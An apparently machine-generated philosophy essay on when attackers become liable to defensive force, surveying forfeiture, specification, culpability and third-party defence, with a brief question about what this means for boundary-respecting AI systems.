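# Liability to defensive harm: how attackers lose their protection against force, and what this means for boundary-based AI ethics

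## Why harming an attacker needs a justification

A person is liable to defensive harm when they have no right, in the circumstances, against a certain harm that someone inflicts in defence, and so that harm does not wrong them. The idea belongs to the ethics of self-defence, which asks when people may injure or kill to protect themselves or others. McMahan (2005), in *The Basis of Moral Liability to Defensive Killing*, took the term "liability" from legal theory to ask what a person who does not deserve death could have done so that killing them would still not wrong them.

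The plainest example is a case that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021) calls Murder. An attacker tries to kill a man out of jealousy over his success, and the victim can save himself only by throwing a grenade that will kill the attacker. Almost everyone except strict pacifists accepts that the victim may throw it, and they mean that the act is justified, not merely excused. An excuse reduces or removes a person's blame but leaves the act wrong. In *Self-Defense*, Thomson (1991) describes a driver who has long hated you and chases you across a meadow in a truck. She argues that you do nothing wrong if you blow up the truck with an anti-tank gun you happen to have.

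Although it may seem obvious that a victim may kill an attacker in self-defense, this permission needs explaining because most people also believe that every human being has a right to life, which includes a right not to be killed by others. In *Self-Defense and Rights*, Thomson (1976) asks how the victim can be free to kill the attacker if the attacker, who is also a human being, has this right too.

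Counting lives does not justify killing the attacker, because one person dies whether or not the victim throws the grenade. If two men attacked him, defending himself would mean two deaths instead of one, yet most people would still let him do it. The fact that he would otherwise die does not justify the killing either, because there are many things a person may not do to stay alive. Someone under fire may not use a passer-by as a shield. In one of Thomson's examples, a prisoner left to starve in a dungeon may not eat a baby whom his captors put in with him.

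The number of lives saved does matter in other cases. The standard example is the runaway trolley, which Philippa Foot introduced in 1967. A trolley is heading for five people, and an engineer can send it down a side-track, where it will kill one workman. Most people think that she may. But if only one person is on the main track, Thomson holds that turning the trolley onto the workman is wrong, whether the person who turns it is a stranger or the one in danger. The engineer's permission therefore depends on the net saving of four lives. Even that is not always enough, since nobody may feed the neighbours' baby to five starving people. The man with the grenade needs no net saving, so his justification has to lie in something about the attacker.

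The two deaths also differ in their aftermath. The attacker has no ground for complaint and no claim to compensation, and he may not fight back. The workman keeps his right, and many people think somebody owes compensation for his death. However, in her 1976 lecture Thomson did not suppose that a driver who turned the trolley would owe the dead man's heirs anything.

### Infringing a right and violating it

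A right against harm is a claim on other people, who owe the holder a duty not to inflict the harm. Thomson argues that acting against such a right is not always wrong. In her example, a child will die without protein. You own plenty of steak, but it is in a locked freezer on your back porch, and you are away for the weekend, nobody knows where. Most people would say that Thomson may break in and take a steak for the child. Yet she would have to pay you afterwards for the steak and the damage, and it is hard to see why she would owe you anything if you had no right that people leave your freezer alone.

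So she distinguishes infringing a right from violating it. Someone infringes your right if they do something you have a right that they not do, whether or not they are justified. They violate it only if they have no justification. Breaking into the freezer is justified, so it infringes your right without violating it.

Thomson counts every violation of a right as an infringement, but McMahan reserves "infringe" for justified acts, so for him no act both infringes and violates the same right. A deeper disagreement is whether it is ever permissible to infringe a right. In 3:16 AM's *On Permissible Killing*, Alec Walen credits Thomson with the standard model of rights but thinks the debate she shaped has reached a dead end and that philosophers need to rethink the model.

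In these terms, the jealous attacker poses an unjust threat, meaning a threat of harm that the person threatened still has a right not to suffer. The victim's grenade also threatens a life. But if the attacker has no right not to be harmed by it, the grenade is not an unjust threat, and he cannot plead self-defence when he tries to stop it. Someone can pose an unjust threat without being to blame. The engineer who turns the trolley poses one to the workman, although she may be right to turn it.

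### Liability, lesser evil and prerogative

Three kinds of justification for harming people without their consent recur in the literature. One is a liability justification, on which the person has no right against the harm in the circumstances. This is the usual justification for harming the jealous attacker. Some who accept it think he has forfeited a right he had before, and others think the right never covered such a case, but they agree that the victim wrongs nobody by harming him.

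Liability is different from desert. If the attacker deserved to die, there would be a reason to kill him even when nobody's life was at stake, and McMahan says that liability gives no such reason. Thomson points out that you, as a private person, have no business punishing the driver in the meadow. She adds that if his desert were what permitted the killing, you could blow up the truck even when shouting a threat would have stopped it.

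A lesser-evil justification permits someone to infringe a right because doing so prevents a much greater harm, as when the engineer diverts the trolley. The people she kills still have a right that she not kill them, so the good has to exceed the harm by a wide margin. She may not kill four people to save five, as she could if only the total of lives counted.

Philosophers disagree about whether someone in the workman's position may fight back. McMahan discusses a bomber pilot in a just war whose justified attack on a military target will kill civilians just across the border in a neutral country. The civilians have an anti-aircraft gun. McMahan argues that the pilot is not liable, because his attack is justified, but that the civilians may still shoot him down, and that he may kill them first. The civilians' permission seems to be of a further kind, open only to people whom a justified act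 would otherwise wrong, so the list of three is probably incomplete.

An agent-relative prerogative is a permission to give one's own interests, or those of people close to one, more weight than an impartial observer would. Philosophers first used the idea to explain why people need not make very large sacrifices to help strangers. Some, including Jonathan Quong, now also use it to justify harming people. Their best example comes from Robert Nozick. You are trapped at the bottom of a well when the wind blows someone down it. She will crush you, and your body will break her fall, unless you vaporise her with a ray gun. She has done nothing, and killing her would end one life to save one. On the prerogative view, you may still fire because the life you would save is your own. You would infringe her right not to be killed, so she may defend herself against you if she can. A passing stranger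 with no tie to either of you does not have this permission to kill her.

Thomson asks why the prerogative would stop there. If what counts is that I am the one at risk, then it should also count in the dungeon, and I could eat the baby. She also doesn't see how morality could let me do something to save myself but forbid me to do it to save someone else. Extending the permission to people I love makes matters worse, since a man might then go undefended because he was boring and nobody loved him. Defenders of the view have added principles that protect most bystanders, though according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy the results still depart from common opinion in many cases. McMahan (2018) rejects the whole approach for innocent people, arguing that where neither liability nor a lesser evil justifies killing them, nothing overrides the constraint against it. Thomson's objection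 seems decisive against an unlimited prerogative, but it is less clear that it defeats a limited one if someone can give a reason for the limits.

### Who endangers whom, and what the defender can know

The jealous man is a culpable attacker because he means to kill, has no justification, and is to blame. Most people who endanger others are not like him, and much of the disagreement between theories of liability is about how far conclusions about him also apply to them.

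A minimally responsible threatener bears some responsibility for an unjust threat without being blameworthy for it. In McMahan's example, a man keeps his car in good repair and always drives carefully, but a freak accident sends the car out of control towards a pedestrian. He is not at fault, but he chose to drive for his own purposes, knowing that this carried a tiny risk to other people. According to Bazargan (2014), in *Killing Minimally Responsible Threats*, people are responsible for a wrongful harm if they cause it in a way that shows a willingness to pursue their own ends at a non-negligible risk of violating the rights of others. They are culpable if the action also shows that they failed to give moral reasons their due weight. The driver meets only the condition for responsibility.

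The person falling down the well is an innocent threat because she endangers someone without being morally responsible for it. A person can also be an innocent threat while acting. Suppose a terrorist has secretly rigged a woman's telephone so that a bomb will kill somebody when she next answers a call. She answers freely, but answering a telephone is not a risky kind of act, and she has no reason to suspect anything. Bazargan concludes that she is not even minimally responsible for the death.

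Authors use these labels differently. In 2005, McMahan called the careful driver an innocent threat and the falling person a nonresponsible threat. Bazargan calls someone whom a tornado throws at another person an innocent threatener, and reserves "non-responsible" for the woman with the telephone.

A bystander is someone who has no part in the danger. Thomson holds that anyone who has no causal involvement in another person's being at risk of death is a bystander to that situation, but she leaves open whether someone very slightly involved could also be one. The status is relative to a situation, so the same person can be a bystander to one danger and the source of another. The workman on the side-track is a bystander, and so is the passer-by whom someone might seize as a shield.

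An apparent threatener seems, on the evidence, to pose an unjust threat but does not. Some apparent threateners are to blame for that appearance, such as a prankster who points a realistic toy gun at a stranger and shouts that it is time to die. Others are blameless. In another of McMahan's cases, a man whose car breaks down on a stormy night knocks at the nearest house to ask for a telephone. He does not know that his identical twin, a notorious murderer, has escaped from prison and is thought to be hiding in the area. The frightened resident mistakes him for the murderer and lunges at him with a knife.

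Whether the resident may attack depends on which kind of permissibility we mean. Fact-relative permissibility concerns what a person may do given all the morally relevant facts. In this sense the resident may not attack, because the man at the door is harmless and has done nothing to lose his rights. Evidence-relative permissibility concerns what a person may do if the beliefs that the available evidence gives decisive reason to hold are true. The resident has strong evidence that the man is a murderer, so the attack may well be permissible in this sense. Derek Parfit drew this distinction, and Bazargan notes the worry that Parfit defines both kinds of wrongness in terms of a third, "ordinary" kind.

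Most of the debate about defensive harm has concerned fact-relative permissibility, because a theory of liability is a theory about which rights people have, and it would be strange if the twin lost his right to life because he looks like his brother. McMahan adds that if justification depended on what the defender reasonably believed, a mistake about the facts would justify the harm, when one would expect it only to excuse it. But people who have a few seconds to act can go only by their evidence, so a theory that makes permissibility depend on facts they cannot know gives them no guidance when they need it.

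Some proposals in AI ethics would have AI systems respect people's boundaries. A boundary here is roughly the causal separation between the inside of a person and their surroundings. Force that stops an attacker will often cross his boundary, just as his attack crosses the victim's. If a system must never cross a person's boundary, may it stop an attacker by force?

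## What an attacker loses, and to whom

Part of the answer depends on what happens to the attacker's own right against force. To call him liable is to say that he has no such right, but not to explain why. Oliver (2018), in *Liability and Culpability*, an Oxford doctoral thesis, follows Massimo Renzo in treating liability as a placeholder for whatever separates the jealous attacker from an innocent passer-by. Lang (2017), in *What Follows from Defensive Non-Liability?*, also calls liability a placeholder, and holds that a theory must state the conditions under which people become liable and explain why those conditions make them liable.

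Lang also describes what the placeholder is for. Once the victim throws his grenade, he threatens the attacker's life just as the attacker threatened his, and without some difference between them each would be free to kill the other. Liability provides that difference, and it also limits the victim's permission to force against the attacker, so he may not kill just anyone whose death would save him. An analysis of liability should preserve both results.

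### Lost rights and rights that never applied

The usual analysis is that the attacker had a right and forfeited it by what he did. Ferzan (2016), in *Forfeiture and Self-Defense*, gives the most exact version. She treats forfeiture as a normative power, an ability to change what people owe one another through one's own choice. Consent is a familiar example of such a power. If you tell a neighbour she may take your car, she no longer has a duty to leave it alone. Ferzan calls forfeiture a negative power. By choosing to violate someone's right, the attacker loses rights of his own, even though losing them was not his aim.

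On Ferzan's account, the jealous man loses only his claims against injuries that the defender knows will prevent his culpable wrong, rather than "the right to life". This answers some crude objections to forfeiture. Nobody may kill him for his organs, since taking them would not stop his attack, and nobody may kill him once he has thrown down his weapon and run. Ferzan also makes necessity and proportionality conditions of the forfeiture itself, so he keeps his right against needless or excessive force, though other philosophers dispute this.

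On Ferzan's analysis, people forfeit their protection against force only by choosing to violate someone's right. The woman whom the wind blows down the well makes no choice, and the careful driver whose car goes out of control chose to drive but not to violate anybody's right, so neither forfeits anything. Anyone who thinks that the people in danger may kill the woman or the driver must either reject the analysis or find a justification that does not depend on forfeiture.

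Kaila Draper defends the rival idea, specification. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she holds that the attacker forfeits nothing, because he never had a right against lethal force in those circumstances. Similarly, someone with a weekday train ticket loses nothing on Saturday, because the ticket never covered Saturdays. Specification makes it easy to describe an attacker who gives up. On Draper's view, his right has had the same content all along and now covers his situation again, whereas a forfeiture theorist has to say that he regains a right he lost a minute earlier.

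It is hard to say what that content is. A list of facts would have to include attacks, the force needed to stop them, how that force compares with the threatened harm, and perhaps much else, and nobody knows how to complete it. If we say instead that people have a right not to be killed wrongly, we have to know whether a killing is wrong before we can tell whether the right forbids it. Specification also cannot account for every case in which harming someone is permissible. If your right to the steak in your freezer had an exception for feeding a hungry child in an emergency, Thomson would owe you nothing for taking it to feed one, but she plainly does owe you something. A specificationist therefore still needs the idea of infringing a right, and has to explain why an attack limits the attacker's right when the child's hunger does not limit yours.

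A forfeiture theorist has to answer almost the same question: why should a person lose this right by attacking someone? Oliver suggests that the dispute is as much about the nature of rights as about liability, because one side thinks that rights can be gained and lost, while the other thinks that people keep their rights but that those rights have very detailed contents. I expect the choice between these views to make little difference to who may harm whom.

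### Duties to bear harm and reasons to discount it

Victor Tadros doubts that liability has to involve losing a right. A woman can be liable to pay her taxes, and it would be odd to say that she has forfeited a right to keep her whole income. The example suggests a broader view, on which people are liable to a harm insofar as they have a duty to bear it, however the duty arose. On this view, the jealous attacker would have a duty to prevent his victim's death even at great harm to himself, so a victim who harms him in self-defense would only be making him bear what he already had a duty to bear.

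This view is attractive partly because it covers people who have done nothing wrong. Tadros describes a child drowning in a pond whom you can save only by losing a finger. Suppose you have a duty to go in. If you were unconscious, and a stranger could save the child only by throwing you in, and you would again lose a finger, it seems that the stranger may do so.

Oliver accepts these verdicts but denies that the duty explains them. In one of his cases, a kidnapper is about to throw a small child off a balcony. The child's father and a bystander both lie unconscious nearby, and you can save the child only by putting one of them underneath to cushion the fall, which will break some of his bones. Most of us would choose the father. But the father is unconscious and can't throw himself under the child, so if people have duties to do only what they can do, he has no duty to do it. Oliver compares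 saying that he has this duty to saying that he has a duty to travel back in time and prevent the kidnapping.

The fact that the father would agree if he were awake is not enough to make him liable. Surgeons rely on the same thought when they operate on an unconscious accident victim, and nobody would say that the patient is liable to surgery. Moreover, a negligent father might well refuse, and Tadros holds that this would not protect him.

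Oliver also gives an example, which he admits is contrived, of a duty without a matching liability. The members of a royal guard have promised to sacrifice themselves for the king whenever they can, but have expressly refused to let anyone else sacrifice them. A villain rolls a boulder towards the throne room, and the only way to save the king is to divert it into the guard room, where it will break a guard's ankle. If the guards could divert it but refused, we could force them to. But if none of them can act or give permission, Oliver thinks nobody else may divert it. He concludes that duties and liabilities tend to go together because the same facts, such as the father's relationship to his child, produce both, not because one produces the other.

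A defender of the duty view can reply that bearing a harm is different from bringing it on oneself. An unconscious man can bear a broken bone without doing anything. The guards never took on a duty to bear harms that other people impose, so on this reading they are not liable and the case is not a counterexample. But having a duty to bear a harm from someone else is very close to having no right against it, which is what we wanted to explain. The view is informative only insofar as it can explain where the duty comes from.

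Oliver proposes that a liability is a reason to give less weight to defensive harms that fall on the liable person. Suppose you can save a life by breaking either the attacker's arm, a harm of 10, or a bystander's finger, a harm of 1. You should still break the arm, so the attacker's liability must reduce the weight of his harm at least tenfold. Oliver uses these numbers only to make the structure clear and does not think they are correct. He points out that in law and finance too, having a liability differs from being liable for a sum. Someone who has agreed to sell shares at a fixed price next month has a liability now, but how much they will have to pay depends on the share price then. Similarly, an attacker can have a strong liability but not be liable to any harm on a particular occasion, because a more culpable attacker could be harmed instead.

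Discounting the harm to attackers helps explain why a victim may kill two of them to save her own life. Their lack of a right against her force does not obviously explain this, because two deaths are still worse than one. If the attackers' deaths count for less, the greater number of deaths does not count decisively against defence.

Discounting the attacker's harm does less well at explaining why the victim owes him no compensation afterwards. If the attacker's broken arm counts for a tenth of its usual weight, one might expect the victim to owe a tenth of the usual compensation. Steinhoff (2015), in *Shortcomings of and Alternatives to the Rights-Forfeiture Theory of Justified Self-Defense*, regards forfeiture's ability to explain the lack of compensation as its great advantage over any account on which a defender overrides a right that the attacker still has. Oliver leaves the relation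 between liabilities and rights open, and I think he needs to say more about it. A reason to discount someone's harm can explain why the victim should prefer to harm the attacker, but by itself it does not explain why the attacker cannot complain.

### What normally goes with liability

A liable attacker has no ground for complaint and no claim to compensation. He also may not fight back, and third parties may intervene only on the victim's side. Clark (2025), in *Mistaken Defense and the Unbundling of Rights*, argues that people can lose these benefits of a right without losing the right itself. The loss of complaint and compensation follows fairly directly from the attacker's having no right against the force. A distinction from the legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld shows that the other two restrictions do not.

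Hohfeld separated claims from liberties. If you have a claim against me that I not hit you, I have a duty to you not to hit you. If I have a liberty to do something, I merely have no duty to you not to do it. Two passengers heading for the last empty seat on a train each have a liberty to take it, but neither has a claim that the other step aside. So when an attacker loses his claim against force, his victim gains only a liberty. Steinhoff stresses in *Self-Defense as Claim Right, Liberty, and Act-Specific Agent-Relative Prerogative* that the victim can have this liberty even if the attacker is free to resist and everyone else is free to stop the victim.

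An attacker may not fight back against his victim's defense because the victim has done nothing to lose his own right. If the attacker shoots the victim to escape the grenade, the attacker violates that right. The attacker never had a liberty to kill his victim, so he did not need to lose one for the ban to apply. This does not settle whether the attacker may save himself harmlessly, for instance by locking a door between them.

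Third parties are harder to account for. Steinhoff adopts the legal scholar Sanford Kadish's argument that a state would wrong its citizens if it forbade them to defend themselves. The attacker's forfeiture does not explain this, since it affects what people owe him, not what the state owes his victim. Steinhoff imagines a villain who threatens to kill legislators and police officers unless they ban self-defence and enforce the ban. An aggressor then shoots at a woman, and when she draws her gun, an officer who fears for his own life tries to wrest it from her. Steinhoff thinks it is clear that she may resist the officer too. He infers that people have a basic claim to defend themselves, which does not derive from the right to life or any other right.

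Her right to life might be enough to explain this, because an officer who disarms her helps the aggressor to kill her. Steinhoff sees no advantage in this explanation. He adds that someone who had waived her right to life could still defend herself, much as the former owner of a Van Gogh could protect the painting from vandals after giving up all claim to it. I am less sure of the judgement about the waived right than of the judgement about the officer, and we need to recognise the right to life anyway. But on either explanation, third parties' duty not to interfere comes from the victim's rights, so an account of what the attacker has lost will not include it.

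### Who may use the force, and who may refuse it

In Ferzan's view, an attacker loses his right against force only towards people who know that they must use defensive force. She denies that forfeiture is like tossing an old sweater on the ground, which gives it up to whoever comes along.

In a case from Steinhoff, Jill is about to murder Bill. Gabi doesn't know this and believes Jill is innocent, but shoots her in the arm for financial gain and happens to save Bill's life. If Jill has lost her right against any injury that would stop her, Gabi does not wrong her. On Ferzan's account, Gabi does wrong her, because Gabi did not know that force was needed. Bill, or a passer-by who saw the threat, could have fired the same shot without wronging Jill. This restriction fits Ferzan's description of what an attacker loses, which is a set of claims against preventive injuries rather than his protection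 in general.

Steinhoff, however, finds it hard to believe that Gabi owes compensation to Jill, a would-be murderer. His intuition is somewhat persuasive, but it may only reflect how little sympathy people have for Jill. It does not show that she had no right against a stranger who was shooting her for money.

Several philosophers hold that a third party may not defend a victim who validly refuses help. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out two explanations, from David Clark and Jonathan Parry. Clark argued in 2023 that because the attacker's liability comes from the victim's right, the victim can restore the attacker's right against harm by refusing protection. A rescuer who goes ahead anyway then wrongs the attacker as well as ignoring the victim's refusal. Parry argues that we may not act for the good of people who validly refuse to let us benefit them. A rescuer therefore cannot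 justify harming the attacker by citing the good of saving the victim, even if the attacker has not regained his right against harm.

The difference matters when an attack has several victims. Suppose a man is mercilessly beating his five adult children, and four of them competently refuse your help while one accepts. Most people think you may step in. Parry can agree, because saving one child is enough to make the force proportionate. Clark can presumably agree too, since the fifth child has not restored any of the father's protection against force.

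In one of Parry's cases, an aggressor is sawing through the cable of a lift with five people inside, and the only way to stop him is with a grenade that will also kill a bystander. Assume that one may kill an innocent person as a side effect of saving five people but not of saving four. Parry holds that the lives of those who refuse rescue don't count towards justifying the bystander's death. If four of the five refuse, the fifth must therefore be left to die. Even one refusal would forbid the rescue, because only four lives would then count. Critics object that this lets one person veto the rescue of four others who want it. But the alternative is to kill the bystander partly for the sake of someone who has declined to be saved. A theory of the attacker's rights doesn't settle the matter by itself, because it is the bystander's death that needs the extra justification.

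Bowen reaches a similar position for groups in *Humanitarian Intervention, Other-Defense, and Consent*. He argues that an intervention must do enough admissible good to justify the burdens it imposes, including those on people who refused it.

Others deny that the victim has such control. Seth Lazar has suggested that a life has value that gives everyone a reason to protect it, whatever its owner wants. Brownlee (2020), in *Acting Defensively for the Sake of Our Attacker*, argues that when we can stop an unjustified attack with force that does not disable the attacker, we have a duty to defend the victim for the attacker's sake as well. On her view, the attacker's right to our assistance grounds this duty, although other considerations can outweigh it. If she is right, a victim who declines help gives up only his own claim to it. But her argument concerns non-debilitating force, and much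 more argument would be needed to justify killing an attacker over his victim's objections.

### When the threat is justified

Ordinarily, the person who poses an unjust threat has no justification, and the person who resists has one. In the trolley case, the engineer has a lesser-evil justification for diverting the trolley from the five people onto the workman, but the workman still has his right not to be killed. Suppose the workman has a grenade he can throw before the engineer diverts the trolley. It would destroy the switch and kill the engineer, and the trolley would hit the five. May he throw it?

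Steinhoff and David Rodin hold that the engineer is liable. She threatens the workman with a harm he has a right not to suffer, and in their view her justification makes no difference. Steinhoff concludes that the workman may kill her even though the five will then die. In support, he points out that people whose rights are justifiably infringed are usually thought to be owed compensation. But being owed compensation doesn't always give someone permission to resist. When a government demolishes houses to build a road, it owes the owners money, but they may not hold off the bulldozers by force.

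McMahan and Jonathan Quong both deny that the engineer is liable, each on the basis of his wider theory. McMahan holds that liability follows from the just distribution of a harm that somebody has to suffer, and he sees no reason of justice to shift this harm onto a person who is acting justifiably. Quong holds that people become liable by treating others as though they lacked rights. The engineer does not treat the workman this way, because her action is justified despite his right.

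Quong and McMahan disagree about what the workman may do. Quong allows him to kill the engineer under an agent-relative prerogative, at least if this does not prevent her from saving the five. McMahan holds that he may not kill her but may save himself without harming her, for example by jamming the switch from a distance, even though the five will then die. This is stricter than the permission McMahan gave in 2005 to the neutral civilians under the bomber's flight path.

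Helen Frowe argues that even the jamming is impermissible. In her view, people with a lesser-evil justification for defending others are typically required to act on it, and morality cannot require the engineer to divert the trolley while permitting the workman to prevent her. She adds that the workman may not kill the engineer even after the five are safe, since the engineer is not liable and her death would not be the lesser evil.

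Frowe's first argument depends on the engineer being required to turn the trolley. Thomson and others think that he may turn it but does not have to, and if they are right, the workman's resistance does not conflict with any requirement. Frowe can reply that we normally must save people when we can do so without risk to ourselves or disproportionate harm to others, and that it is hard to see why this case should be an exception. Her argument about killing the engineer afterwards assumes that liability and lesser evil are the only justifications available, which Quong denies. Those who find it incredible that the workman must stand and wait for the trolley can therefore choose between a theory of liability that ignores justification and a prerogative that needs limits. I think the prerogative is the better choice, because it does not equate the engineer with the jealous attacker.

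### From a missing right to a permission

Steinhoff argues that an attacker's lack of a right against being harmed does not by itself justify harming him. A 500-year-old oak has no right not to be cut down, but that does not justify felling it. Similarly, suppose the owner of a pharmacy tells Pauline, a celebrity, that she may smash his window whenever she likes, because the publicity would be good for business. If she knows that his deranged brother will kill a hundred people when she does it, she must not smash the window, even though doing so would not infringe the owner's right. Steinhoff also thinks that she acts without justification if she has forgotten the owner's permission and smashes the window as an act of vandalism.

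Steinhoff uses the case of Gabi to argue that harming someone who has no right against the harm can be unjustified even when it serves a valuable end. Gabi's shot was proportionate and necessary to save Bill, and in Steinhoff's view Jill had no right against it. Yet nobody would say that Gabi was justified in shooting, for money, someone she believed to be innocent.

Rodin tries to answer the general worry by arguing that the liberty to kill in self-defence amounts to more than other liberties, because it is an exception to a general presumption against killing and protects a legitimate interest. Steinhoff replies that a presumption against killing can hardly turn a bare liberty to kill into a justification for killing, and that a liberty does not protect anyone from interference.

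Ferzan has a better answer, which is that forfeiture is only "defeasibly sufficient" for permissibility, meaning that it is enough unless something else defeats it. The hundred deaths in Pauline's case would defeat it. The oak is a poor comparison because it has not done anything, whereas an attacker loses his right by threatening someone, and that threat is also a reason to use force against him. Gabi is no counterexample either, because on Ferzan's view Jill never lost her right against someone who did not know that force was needed.

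This reply concedes that the attacker's missing right is only part of what justifies the defence, and that the reason to stop the attack is also needed. Ferzan still holds that a defender who knows the facts needs no further permission once the attacker has forfeited his right. Her treatment of Gabi is more open to doubt. Someone who thinks permissibility is fact-relative could say that Gabi's shot was permissible, because it saved Bill and did only modest harm to his would-be murderer, and that we condemn Gabi rather than the shot. Steinhoff's example counts against forfeiture theories only if an agent's beliefs or intentions can affect whether the act is permissible.

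Steinhoff's own solution is that defenders have an agent-relative prerogative tied to a particular kind of act. They may give especially great weight to their interest in defending themselves, but not to most other ways of pursuing their interests. He denies that the basic claim to self-defence could provide this permission. If everyone had promised not to stop you from killing a cat, we would all wrong you by stopping you, but it might still be impermissible for you to kill it.

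Lang also looks for the missing element in the victim, but in her rights. She is not liable to the harm that threatens her, and her rights exist to protect her interests, so she ordinarily has some permissible way to protect them. Lang thinks this explains more of the permission to use force than the attacker's liability does, and that we should understand liability as the counterpart of the victim's non-liability. His proposal supplies the reason to act that Steinhoff found lacking. But the victim is just as innocent when she can survive only by using a passer-by as a shield. Lang answers that the proper target is whoever threatens her without a right to, and the passer-by does not threaten her. That makes liability depend on posing a causal threat, which would make the woman falling down the well liable just as the jealous attacker is.

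## The view that only culpable attackers lose their protection

The jealous attacker and the woman falling down the well will each kill someone unless the person in danger kills them first. Only the attacker is to blame for the danger, so on the culpability account only he loses his protection against defensive force.

In *Culpable Aggression*, Ferzan (2012) states the account exactly, describing two ways an aggressor can become liable to lethal force. In the first, he forms an intention to kill the defender purposefully, knowingly or recklessly, without justification or excuse, and the defender must kill him to survive. In the second, he acts in a way that he knows could make the defender believe these conditions hold, again without justification or excuse, as when he bluffs with a fake weapon. In either case, the defender does not wrong him by using force intended to repel the apparent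 attack.

People act recklessly when they consciously disregard an unjustifiable risk, so even a reckless aggressor is aware of what he is doing. The conditions do not include negligence, which is failing to notice a risk that one should have noticed, and Ferzan doubts that people forfeit anything by choosing unreasonably if they are not aware of doing wrong. The account therefore does not cover many people who attack others. In *Self-Defense and the State*, Ferzan calls them innocent aggressors and gives the examples of people who attack because they are insane, immature or mistaken.

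### Why a blameworthy choice and not bad luck

Ferzan claims that an attacker loses his rights as a fitting consequence of what he chose to do, however likely resistance was. He doesn't have to know that he is losing them, just as a murderer can deserve punishment without believing that he does. Ferzan rejects the view that the attacker loses his rights because he knew the risk he was taking, as a skier knows that she may break a leg. If that view were true, attackers would lose more of their rights in Texas than in Australia, because victims in Texas are more likely to have guns.

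Ferzan appeals to fairness to explain why the loss is fitting. In American law, criminal defendants have a right to confront the witnesses against them. Suppose a defendant murders a witness and then complains that he cannot confront her. He loses the right, because upholding his complaint would let him gain from the murder. Ferzan thinks an attacker is in a similar position. He treats his victim as if she had no right against harm, while relying on his own to keep her from resisting. Ferzan compares this to a land grab in which the attacker moves his fence onto his victim's land, and forfeiture moves it back.

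Ferzan argues that if an attacker kept his protection while ignoring his victim's, he would do better than people who restrain themselves, and would do so because he does not restrain himself. Ferzan concedes that the attacker gains no new rights over his victim, who still has all of hers, which is why the attack is wrong.

This reasoning does not apply to a person who takes every reasonable care and still endangers somebody, because she has not claimed the protection of rules that she refuses to follow. Ferzan therefore thinks it is unfair for people to lose rights by making a reasonable choice. She also thinks that forfeiture respects attackers as agents, because it makes their rights depend on their choices. This is partly an answer to George Fletcher, who complained that forfeiture turns the attacker into an outlaw whom anyone may kill like a wolf or a fly.

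The fairness argument gives a good reason to think that culpable attackers lose their protection, but a weaker reason to think that only they do. Ferzan doubts that all forfeitures have the same basis, so someone could accept everything she says about land grabs and still hold that people who choose risky activities forfeit protection on some other basis. She needs a separate argument against that view, and her appeal to what is fair to a reasonable person will not persuade those who think it even less fair to make the victim bear the harm.

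The account has a clear advantage over theories that weigh the attacker's life against the victim's. Ferzan imagines a doctor working on a cure for cancer who attacks a criminal law theorist. If we had to weigh their value to society, the theorist might have to let the doctor kill him. The culpability account avoids this result because the doctor's usefulness does not restore the right he lost by attacking.

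### Degrees of culpability

An aggressor either meets Ferzan's conditions or does not. Richard Arneson's version is graded by culpability, and the more culpable party forfeits protection first. Like most people, Arneson (2018) accepts that you may kill an assailant who is trying to kill you for no good reason but may not severely harm a bystander to escape a runaway truck.

Suppose two men are attacking you together, one eagerly and the other because the first has threatened his family. If shooting either man would end the attack, under Arneson's principle you should shoot the eager one. If you can only reach the frightened one, he still loses his protection before you do, because he is more culpable than you are. A simple culpability threshold doesn't determine which man to shoot, and under it the frightened man may keep his protection if the threat to his family excuses him.

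A graded principle also has trouble when the parties differ little or not at all in fault. If any difference is enough, a trivial lapse could decide who lives. Requiring a large difference avoids this but brings back a threshold. When nobody is at fault, as in the well case, we can't use the principle to decide whom to save.

### Attackers who contribute nothing to the danger

Culpability looks most plausible as a basis for liability when attackers are blameworthy but harmless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adapts a case from Lars Christie in which five riflemen are about to wrongfully execute a prisoner of war. Only one rifle has real bullets, and none of the men knows which. The prisoner has a hidden gun, and if he kills any of them, the rest will run away.

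If people can be liable only for threats to which they contribute, four of these men are not liable at all, and the prisoner may shoot only the fifth. This is hard to believe, because all five made the same choice on the same evidence and differ only in which rifle each happened to pick up. The culpability account explains why this difference should not matter. If a careful person cannot lose her rights through bad luck, it seems only consistent that a would-be killer should not be protected by good luck.

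But suppose the four men know they are firing blanks, and so can't be trying to kill the prisoner. Bazargan's work on complicity suggests that they are still liable. In a case adapted from his 2013 paper, a gang robs a bank and posts one member, Bob, as a lookout, although they would have gone ahead without one. Bob immediately falls asleep. The robbers then threaten to kill a witness, and a passer-by can save her only by shooting Bob, which will make the others flee.

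Bob made no difference to the robbery, but he still seems to be a legitimate target. Bazargan draws on Christopher Kutz's idea of a participatory intention, an intention to do one's part in something a group does together. Bob shares this intention with the men holding the guns. According to Bazargan, people who intentionally take part in a joint project can be liable to harm that prevents threats from other members, even if their own part has no effect. This would cover the riflemen who know they have blanks, since each is still doing his part in the execution.

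Bazargan's argument does not obviously support the culpability account, though. A rifleman who believed, on excellent evidence, that the execution was just would have the same participatory intention as the others but would not be culpable. If he is liable too, then his participation makes him liable. A defender of the culpability account should instead say that he is not liable, because a rifleman's participation connects him to what the other men do, but his culpability determines whether he loses any rights because of it.

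Some such connection is necessary, because not every kind of culpability makes a person liable to defensive force. McMahan (2005), in *Self-Defense and Culpability*, imagines a driver coming towards a pedestrian while telling lies to his wife on the phone. Like any moving car, his poses a slight risk to the pedestrian, but it would be absurd to think that his lies make him liable to force that would reduce this risk. McMahan therefore asks what an aggressor has to be culpable for.

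McMahan then describes a harder case. A woman attacks you in an alley, but you have secretly replaced her bullets with blanks. While she is still firing, a sniper aims at you from a tiny basement window. You cannot hit the sniper, but if you shoot the woman, her body will fall in front of the window and save you. She is culpably trying to kill you, and killing her is necessary to save your life, but she has nothing to do with the sniper. McMahan points out that if you may kill her now, it is hard to see why you may not kill her a minute later, when she has thrown down her gun and is leaving, or the next day, if she happens to walk past at the right moment.

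Ferzan's 2012 conditions cover shooting the rifleman but not the woman, because they cover only force that the defender intends to repel the aggressor's own apparent attack. The prisoner who shoots a rifleman is breaking up an attack that the man is taking part in, whereas you would be using the woman as a barricade against somebody else's attack. But many people, including McMahan, are inclined to think that you may shoot her. A case adapted from Tadros supports the same conclusion. Evelyn and Fred have each hired a hit man to kill Wayne, and both hit men arrive at once. Wayne can survive only by using Fred as a shield against Evelyn's hit man and Evelyn as a shield against Fred's. If he may do this, people can be liable to harm that averts threats they neither caused nor took part in. McMahan admits that he does not know where to draw the line between the woman in the alley and the lying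 husband.

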